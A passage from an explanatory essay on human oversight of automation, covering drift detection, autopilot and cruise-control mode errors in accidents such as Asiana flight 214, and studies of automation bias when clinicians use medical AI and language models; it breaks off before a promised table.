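S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x(t) is how far the latest reading is above normal, and S is a running total that starts at zero. Each step subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation does not build up. The total never falls below zero, so a long normal spell does not delay a later alarm.

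Suppose readings normally vary around zero, but from the sixth reading onwards a fault raises their average to a little over 1. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, the test gives:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The alarm sounds at the tenth reading, the fifth since the fault began. An ordinary alarm set at 3 would have stayed silent, because no single reading went above 1.6. An ordinary alarm set at 0.8 would have caught the fault at once but also given a false alarm at the third reading.

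The average delay is roughly h divided by the difference between the rise and k. Raising h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The test may never catch a rise smaller than k, and it detects only upward changes, so to catch drift in both directions, engineers need to run a second copy with the signs reversed.

Such a test can't help if it monitors the wrong quantity. If x had been the difference between the Royal Majesty's two dead-reckoning positions, S would have stayed near zero until the ship reached the shoal. In the China Airlines case, x would have to be the position of the control wheel, because the wings stayed nearly level until the autopilot reached its limit.

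### Is poor feedback the real fault?

Norman blamed designs that give people too little feedback, rather than automation itself. He thought automation had become capable enough to take over routine control, but not to handle every abnormality or keep the crew properly informed, so making it either simpler or more capable would be an improvement. He suggested that designers neglect feedback because an automatic device can work without informing anybody, so their job seems finished once the device works.

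He supported this with a thought experiment. One captain hands control to an autopilot and another to the first officer, so neither captain is flying. If fuel starts to leak from one wing, the first officer will probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot will turn the wheel without alerting the captain.

Norman also described an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain, who did not survive, had become incapacitated during the approach and may have died of a heart attack before the impact. The first officer had warned him that they were too low and got no answer, but this was not unusual, because the captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains subtly feigned incapacitation, and a quarter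 of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The Cape Cod crash shows that people can lose track of a situation without automation, but it also weakens the thought experiment, because a human pilot can be as uninformative as an autopilot.

A more serious difficulty is that the information was available in all of Norman's cases, as he acknowledged. The autopilots turned the control wheels in front of the crew. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Norman answered that the wheel was not a very noticeable clue. He thought feedback needs to bring a problem to people's attention, as a colleague's remark does.

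This is reasonable, but calling a signal poor feedback just because the crew missed it would be as circular as the complacency explanations that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. Researchers would need a separate measure of how noticeable the signal was. Norman planned a formal experiment on the two situations in the thought experiment, which would be a fairer test than past accidents.

The Royal Majesty case provides evidence both for and against Norman's theory. The small letters on the GPS screen fit the theory well. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant and used position figures from the same receiver for their hourly plots, yet they testified that they had not seen the letters during their watches. But the lookouts' reports were the kind of feedback Norman wanted, spoken remarks from attentive colleagues, and the officer on watch still did nothing. The China Airlines captain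 also missed the steepening bank, even though the instrument clearly showing it was right next to the airspeed indicator he was watching.

Better feedback, such as a continuous alarm, would probably have saved the Royal Majesty on the first afternoon by sending somebody to check the receiver. It is less likely to help an operator who already trusts another display or is absorbed in another problem. It is also hard to design. Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusual correction, but nobody in 1989 knew how to build a system that would recognise unexpected trends in general and report them without becoming a "back-seat driver".

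### Models that decline after release

A machine-learning model can drift without any part of it breaking. The model stays the same while patients, equipment and record-keeping change, so the patterns it learned from old records fit new patients less well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of models that predicted hospital deaths, using 1.83 million patient records from Maryland. The models could remain effective for over a year, but their performance gradually declined.

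Hospital staff may not find out for some time that an AI system's predictions have become less accurate, because they can only judge a prediction once they know what happened to the patient. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that patients may already have suffered serious harm by the time clinicians detect a decline. Average results can also hide a decline that affects only one group of patients.

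In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Their risk estimates often became too high or too low before the systems got noticeably worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Missing or late input data gave early warning, while monitoring patients' outcomes revealed problems later. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit, an Israeli health service, detected a shift in the results of one blood test by monitoring a model's 48 inputs. The shift could have affected the predictions if the model had given that test more weight.

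Even when the outcomes are known, the most familiar measure of performance may not show a decline. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to rank more than five million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the patients' outcomes. They counted the top tenth as high risk, a cut-off the agency uses in several programmes.

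| Share of all patients | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, went into hospital or died | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| High risk, did neither | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Not high risk, went into hospital or died | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not high risk, did neither | 88.05% | 88.45% |

The algorithm's overall accuracy, the sum of the first and last rows, was 89.87% in both years. But the share of patients labelled high risk who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the algorithm wrongly labelled about 18,000 more people as high risk.

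The main reason is that the share of patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the cut-off still selected a tenth of patients. The algorithm ranked patients almost as well as before, since in both years the high-risk group included about 48% of those who went into hospital or died. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores and associate the later change with the pandemic. The comparison begins before the algorithm came into use in January 2019.

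Among 50 high-risk patients followed by one nurse, an average of about nine would have been hospitalized or died within 90 days at the 2016 rate, and about seven at the 2020 rate. The nurse could not have told from her own patients whether that difference was more than chance.

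## How hidden modes mislead operators

A mode change alters a machine's behaviour at once, unlike drift, which alters it gradually. An operator who misses the change will keep giving commands that suited the old mode. Taking an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another is called a mode error.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that has one set of buttons for a television, a VCR and two other devices. A user presses "VCR" and then "play" to start a film. When the phone rings, she presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" works only in television mode. The remote doesn't show which mode it is in, so she has to remember which mode button she pressed last.

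The same confusion can be much more serious in a cockpit. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same small display. A setting of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 600 feet per minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend about four times as fast as intended. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed in France after an abnormally fast descent. According to Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, investigators found that the crew had unintentionally commanded the descent because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

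### Mode changes that nobody ordered

The remote control changes mode only when somebody presses a button, but an airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode without a command. It does so when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude at which it should level off, or a built-in limit. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot selected a climb so steep that the airspeed left its safe range, the system dropped the selected climb rate and switched to another mode. Losing a sensor signal can also cause a mode change, as when the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning.

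The other pilot can change the mode too. On the 737-300, a pull on the control column replaced the selected climb mode with one that held whatever climb rate the pull had produced. Turbulence or an accidental touch can also change the mode. Rosenkrans quotes a 737 captain who flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn in 2007. The system stopped following the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In another incident the same year, a first officer wiping down a DC-9's autopilot panel knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb.

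Sometimes the effect of a pilot's command depends on circumstances he has not noticed. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, after the pilot put it into a mode called open descent, apparently without realising. In this mode the engines idle and the aircraft descends as steeply as needed to maintain its speed, regardless of any programmed altitude limits. One of at least three ways to enter the mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within those 200 feet, so he had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

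This is an extreme case of an automation surprise, in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operators did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces such surprises to an earlier misunderstanding, such as a missed mode change. From then on, the crew expects the system to do something other than what it is set to do. Crews generally discover the difference from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to correct it. The risk is greatest when a system acts without an immediate command and gives weak feedback, and its operators do not fully understand it.

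### What airline pilots failed to predict

To learn how common such misunderstandings were, Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The figure was 54% among pilots who had not flown a computerised cockpit before and 11% among the 19 who had. These percentages are rough because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer.

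Pilots filed 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about how the system calculated and flew a descent. One crew waited for a programmed descent to begin, but the aircraft stayed level. Air traffic control had earlier told them to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. While they worked this out, their airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the system descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

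The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The pilots soon mastered recipes for standard tasks, but in later sessions they had the same difficulties that experienced pilots had reported.

For the main experiment, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the survey's problem areas into the flight and put questions to the pilots during quiet periods. Routine tasks such as changing the route gave trouble to fewer than six pilots. Less usual situations went much worse:

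| Question or task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Which two main mode indications will appear during takeoff? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| At what altitude does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew |
| How do you leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing signals? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

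The missing step in the first row was to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they advance again. Only four pilots disconnected it immediately, and one of them thought doing so was simply standard procedure.

The pilots were describing what they would do, and in a real aborted takeoff some might have felt the levers move and held them back. The researchers also chose situations they expected to be difficult. The results therefore do not show how often pilots make such errors in normal flying. But one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the results do show that pilots can fly a system successfully for years without learning how it behaves outside their routine.

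Experience helped, but less than might be expected. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced group did much better on only three of the problems built into the flight. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots keep to a few methods they know well and rarely meet situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge.

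Some failures occurred because pilots did not notice a change, rather than because they lacked knowledge. During the final descent, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. The researchers did not time this precisely, but they concluded that making something disappear may be a poor way to signal a fault.

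Pilots can miss a mode change even when the display highlights it. Airliner displays commonly draw a green box briefly around a new mode, but Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of these changes. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed every change in the normal way.

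### A test of whether a display is adequate

More training might have closed many of these gaps, but the human-factors researcher Asaf Degani had an experience on the road that perfect knowledge of the machine would not have prevented.

A driver in slow traffic on a rainy night set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at around 60 for about ten miles, and forgot the cruise control was engaged. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve at a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal and let the car slow down. Just below 40 miles per hour, the cruise control took over and the car sped out of his control into the intersection, where luckily there were no other cars.

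Andre and Degani describe the cruise control as a set of states, with events that move it from one to another. The table simplifies their account and gives the outcome of one event, in which the driver takes his foot off the gas pedal and the car slows to 40.

| State | Who controls the speed | Position of the switch | What happens at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Off | Car keeps slowing |
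| 2. On, no speed set | Driver | On | Car keeps slowing |
| 3. On, 40 mph stored, but cancelled by braking | Driver | On | Car keeps slowing |
| 4. On, 40 mph set, driver pressing the gas pedal to go faster | Driver | On | Cruise control holds 40 |
| 5. On and holding 40 mph | Cruise control | On | Already at 40 |

When a driver is doing 60 with his foot on the pedal, the car could be in state 2, 3 or 4. The controls look the same in all three, and no light shows when the cruise control is engaged, so he cannot tell what will happen when he lets the car slow down, even if he has memorized this table.

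The example leads to a general test. Let s and t be any two states of a machine, e an event, and δ(s, e) the state that follows when e happens in state s. Let d(s) be everything the operator can observe in state s, including the machine's outward behaviour. The display is adequate if, for every pair of states and every event:

if d(s) = d(t), then d(δ(s, e)) = d(δ(t, e))

Two states that look the same must respond to each event in ways that also look the same. An operator who knows the machine can then predict what she will see next from what she sees now. She can also do this for a sequence of events, because the condition holds at each step. If a display fails this test, at least one event has two possible outcomes, and she cannot tell in advance which will occur.

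An operator could still predict the outcome if she remembered how the machine had reached its present state. Andre and Degani rule out relying on memory, arguing that the display should provide the information. This is reasonable for the cruise control, since Degani had plenty of time to forget during ten miles of driving.

Designers can use the test to work out what to add. A light that comes on when the cruise control is engaged would distinguish state 4 from states 2 and 3. States 2 and 3 would still look alike, even though pressing "resume" returns the car to 40 in state 3 and state 2 has no stored speed to return to. Showing the stored speed as well as the light distinguishes all three states, and it also lets the driver see at what speed the cruise control will take over.

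Engineers cannot check an airliner's modes by hand in this way, but software can search the combinations. Researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins built a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system and analysed part of it. Rosenkrans reports that they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and commands with unintended side effects. This approach requires a list of the machine's states and events, and engineers cannot write a useful one for a learned model.

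Passing the test makes prediction possible, but the operator still has to read the display and know what it means. On Asiana Airlines flight 214, the display showed the crew the crucial mode.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was good, but the airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), which is based on the accident report, the pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only 33.5 hours in this type of aircraft, and the pilot monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor.

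The aircraft was too high about five nautical miles from the runway. What followed was a mode error and then a misunderstanding about the autothrottle:

| What the pilot flying did | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing | No immediate effect | The descent continued |
| Less than a minute later, chose "flight level change" mode | A faster descent | Thrust increased and the aircraft began to climb towards 3,000 feet |
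| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle would go back to controlling speed | The autothrottle went into "hold" mode and stopped controlling speed |

"Flight level change" takes the aircraft up or down to the selected altitude. The button would have produced a descent if the pilot had not just selected a higher altitude.

HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, explains that the word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), two of the accident's investigators say that the system marked the mode change for ten seconds. Neither pilot noticed it, nor did a third pilot who was observing. The pilot flying had not announced his choice of "flight level change", although the airline's procedures required it, and his colleague was busy with the flaps.

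The crew then came close to restoring speed control by accident. After the autopilot was off, the pilots switched off their flight directors, which display steering guidance, but the instructor switched his back on, so the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

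At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly 137 knots, and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path. Both readings looked reassuring, but the speed was still falling. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Once the speed was too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying took at least 24. By the time they tried to climb away, the aircraft was below 100 feet and too slow to climb.

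The pilot flying told investigators that he believed the autothrottle was "always working". FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" it had not maintained the speed. The aircraft had a "wake-up" feature that could switch the autothrottle on when the speed fell too low, but not in hold mode. Other Asiana pilots had similar misunderstandings, and even a test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had once expected the feature to work in that mode.

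However, a ground instructor at Asiana told investigators that he had warned a group of students, including the pilot flying, about this exception. If he remembered correctly, the pilot had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, which people have learned but fail to apply when they need it.

### Dividing the blame

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) identifies the crew's errors as the probable cause of the accident. The crew managed the descent poorly, unintentionally deactivated speed control, did not monitor airspeed adequately, and delayed abandoning the landing. The report lists the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not describe these systems adequately, which made a mode error more likely. Other contributing factors include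 fatigue and weak supervision by the instructor. The investigators still wanted a simpler design as well as better training.

Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to maintain airspeed, but it argued that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed even in hold mode. KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). That record is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because the lack of this protection matters only when a crew leaves the thrust at idle in hold mode and then fails to watch the speed, which can have happened on few of those flights.

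Board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, said of the documentation, "If you piece it all together, you could understand this," but added that it was not clearly presented to the pilot, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. In practice, HOLD was hidden from a busy crew who did not expect the mode to change, although it was not a hidden mode by the formal test. The display distinguished it from speed mode, so a pilot who saw the word and knew the exception could have predicted that the engines would stay at idle.

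Woods and Sarter reject the choice between "human error" and "over-automation" and instead describe a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. This description fits the Asiana crash, where investigators identified exactly where coordination failed. Without that detail, the phrase could become as empty as "complacency." Either a wake-up feature that worked in hold mode or an earlier look at the airspeed would probably have prevented the accident. A pilot who checks the airspeed can catch a loss of speed from any cause, while an automatic feature still works when the crew is tired or distracted.

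### Would showing every state overload the operator?

A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement. Critics of adding more information to displays can reasonably object that operators already miss much of what displays show, and that more indications would make the important ones harder to find.

Experience with spoken announcements supports this objection. Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change. Airlines told an American working group that crews found this burdensome and that calling out normal, expected changes could be counterproductive. The FAA's *ACT ARC Rec 16-3* (2016) adds that crews often missed these callouts or deliberately left them out.

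But a display can show a mode without interrupting anybody. Under the formal test, designers can also show several states as one whenever the difference between them will not affect anything the operator later observes. For example, Andre and Degani divide the active state of the cruise control into accelerating, decelerating and holding a constant speed. Braking cancels the cruise control in all three, so the driver does not need a separate light for each to know what the brake will do.

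Deciding which events to include is difficult. In the China Airlines accident, an autopilot correcting gently and one close to its limit produced almost the same flight path. A designer who considered only the pilot's commands might have merged those two states. Considering a further loss of engine power as well would have required showing them separately, because the autopilot could cope with that loss in only one of them. How well the test guards against overload therefore depends on how well designers can foresee what might happen to the machine.

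Another solution is to have fewer modes. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design for a future system with only seven, to cover everything from taxiing to landing. Its indications would describe the aircraft's movement in words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to memorise the rules of each mode. Pilots might lose little, since Sarter and Woods found that they mastered only some of the available modes. But manufacturers offer many modes because airlines want different functions and the most precise or economical way to fly varies with the circumstances. Removing a mode that one crew never uses could make another airline use more fuel.

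## Why advice from learned models is hard to check

Engineers can at least list an airliner's modes and say what each one does. They can't do this for a learned model, such as a neural network trained to look for cancer in breast X-rays, because nobody can sort the images it might receive into a short list of kinds it handles well or badly.

Suppose the network marks nothing on two X-rays, and the second patient has cancer. The radiologist sees the same result both times, so the display fails the same test as the cruise control. A warning light would not fix this, because there is no reliable signal inside the network that the second answer is wrong. Many models give a probability with each answer, which helps if the probabilities match how often the model is right. But they can become too high or too low over time, as Kopanitsa found in hospital systems.

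A learned model's errors are also less regular. A Boeing 777 pilot can learn one rule, that the autothrottle will not activate by itself in hold mode. A doctor can also learn some of a model's weak points, such as that software for finding aneurysms (bulges in arteries) may mark harmless variations in anatomy that resemble them. But other errors follow no rule she could memorise, and rewording her question to a language model can change which findings it reports.

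A language model's wrong diagnosis is usually a well-written paragraph about a real disease, which makes it harder to notice than a broken instrument's error, which often shows up as a blank or absurd reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent wording could make automation bias more likely, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

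Hospitals can leave the final decision to a doctor, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can correct a model's errors only if the errors are detectable. They warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw each image with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

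| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not readings made without any, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy. The system was also simulated, and the researchers chose its error rate.

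A later trial tested whether training protects doctors who use a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

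Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If performance on those three was unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians.

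Neither experiment shows whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than having no AI advice. Whether a hospital benefits overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how often staff notice.

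### Missed cancers and false alarms

An AI tool can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer on an X-ray by not marking it (an error of omission), or to act on a harmless shadow by marking it (an error of commission). *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, judged them again with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something suspicious.

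The readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% (ten cancers) alone to 39% (between five and six) with the tool. The tool's false marks on healthy cases did not increase false alarms. The readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the tool, compared with 21% alone.

It makes sense that a missing mark does more harm than a false one. The person reading the image can judge a false mark in a few seconds because it shows her where to look. If there is no mark, she can only check the tool by searching the whole image, which is the job the tool was supposed to make easier. Foroughi and colleagues found a similar difference with automated displays.

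Another explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to recall patients for further tests when they had the tool, which would reduce both detection and false alarms. The fixed order of the two rounds also makes it harder to rule out other changes. Eye-tracking offers only modest support for the idea that the readers searched less. On the missed cancers, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

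Less experienced readers do make errors of commission. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of those scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the pattern is plausible because it takes skill to tell an aneurysm from a harmless variation, even when the software shows where to look.

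### Findings that a narrow question leaves out

A language model can also omit a dangerous finding because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule together with something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario with different instructions. When the instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the results were much worse:

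| Model | Urgent finding reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

Each model could report the finding when the question was broad, so the comparison separates omission from inability. With a third instruction, to report only the nodule, every model left out every urgent finding. That result is less worrying because the models followed the instruction. A doctor who asks for a nodule work-up, by contrast, would certainly want to know about a collapsed lung.

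Some of these models are old. The gap ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models that Shin tested, and one leading model kept reporting safety-critical findings despite narrow instructions. Larger models were not consistently better. In a separate test of 24 scenarios, a second AI process with an open-ended instruction to look for problems recovered every omitted finding.

Omissions are hard to catch by reading a model's answer carefully. Every sentence about a nodule may be correct even though the answer leaves out something else on the scan. To find what is missing, a doctor has to go back to the scan, which she is less likely to do if she trusts the model.

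A simple calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a doctor working alone notices 70% of urgent findings, and a model reports half of them. If she accepts everything the model reports and still notices 70% of the rest, together they miss 15% (0.5 × 0.3). But if she notices only 40% of the rest because the model didn't report them, roughly the fall that Taib and colleagues measured, they miss 30% (0.5 × 0.6), as many as she would have missed alone. This assumes that the findings the model omits are no harder to spot than the others.

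### When an explanation helps

Developers often propose that models explain their advice, since a doctor who can see why a model chose a diagnosis might notice bad reasoning. Early experiments outside medicine were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied too heavily on AI advice that came with simple explanations, but less so when the design made them think first.

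Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because following a highlighted route takes much less effort than finding one. By contrast, if an AI highlights the words that influenced its answer about a legal argument, the reader still has to work through the argument.

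An example with invented numbers makes the tradeoff clearer. A model's advice is wrong in 10% of cases, and accepting wrong advice does damage worth 90 minutes of work, so always accepting it costs 9 minutes per case on average. The doctor can diagnose a case correctly herself in 10 minutes. Now suppose an explanation lets her check the advice in v minutes, and the check reveals a share d of the errors. If she finds an error, she does the case herself. In general, with p for the error rate, L for the damage and r for the time to do the case herself, checking costs

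v + pdr + p(1 − d)L

and it is better than accepting the advice when v is less than pd(L − r).

| Explanation | What she does | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None, so checking means doing the case herself | Accepts the advice | 9 minutes |
| Allows a two-minute check that reveals 80% of errors | Checks | 4.6 minutes |
| Allows the same check, but convinces her that only 1% of answers are wrong | Accepts the advice | 9 minutes |
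| Allows a two-minute check that reveals only 20% of errors | Accepts the advice | 9 minutes |

An explanation halves the operator's costs if it makes checking quick and exposes most errors. In the third row, the same explanation is worthless because it also raises her trust so much that she stops checking. In the last row, it fails because it sounds nearly as convincing when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

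Medical trials of AI explanations have produced mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by systematically biased advice. But a study in Milan led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane found a large benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers had altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one grade. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

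A heatmap could well make checking easier, since the radiologist can see at once whether it highlights the suspicious area. However, the heatmaps came in the last round, when the readers had the most practice. The errors created by altering recommendations may also have been easier to catch than real ones. If the heatmaps still showed what had driven the original recommendation, they would sometimes have conflicted with the altered one, whereas the heatmap for a model's real mistake could be consistent with that mistake.

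Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in a randomised experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. One group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

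When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a plain diagnosis. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced reasoning, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. Reasoning's advantage over a plain diagnosis remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences in accuracy, but it was no longer significant among cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

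The ranked list did the most harm. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, though a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. Perhaps the short justifications made the first choice look as if someone had already weighed it against the others.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A model can also cite sources, so that a doctor can look up a guideline instead of trusting the model's account of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical texts before answering. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from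 70.8% to 82.6%.

The most informative cases are those in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first. The table gives the share of these cases in which the physician ended up with the right answer.

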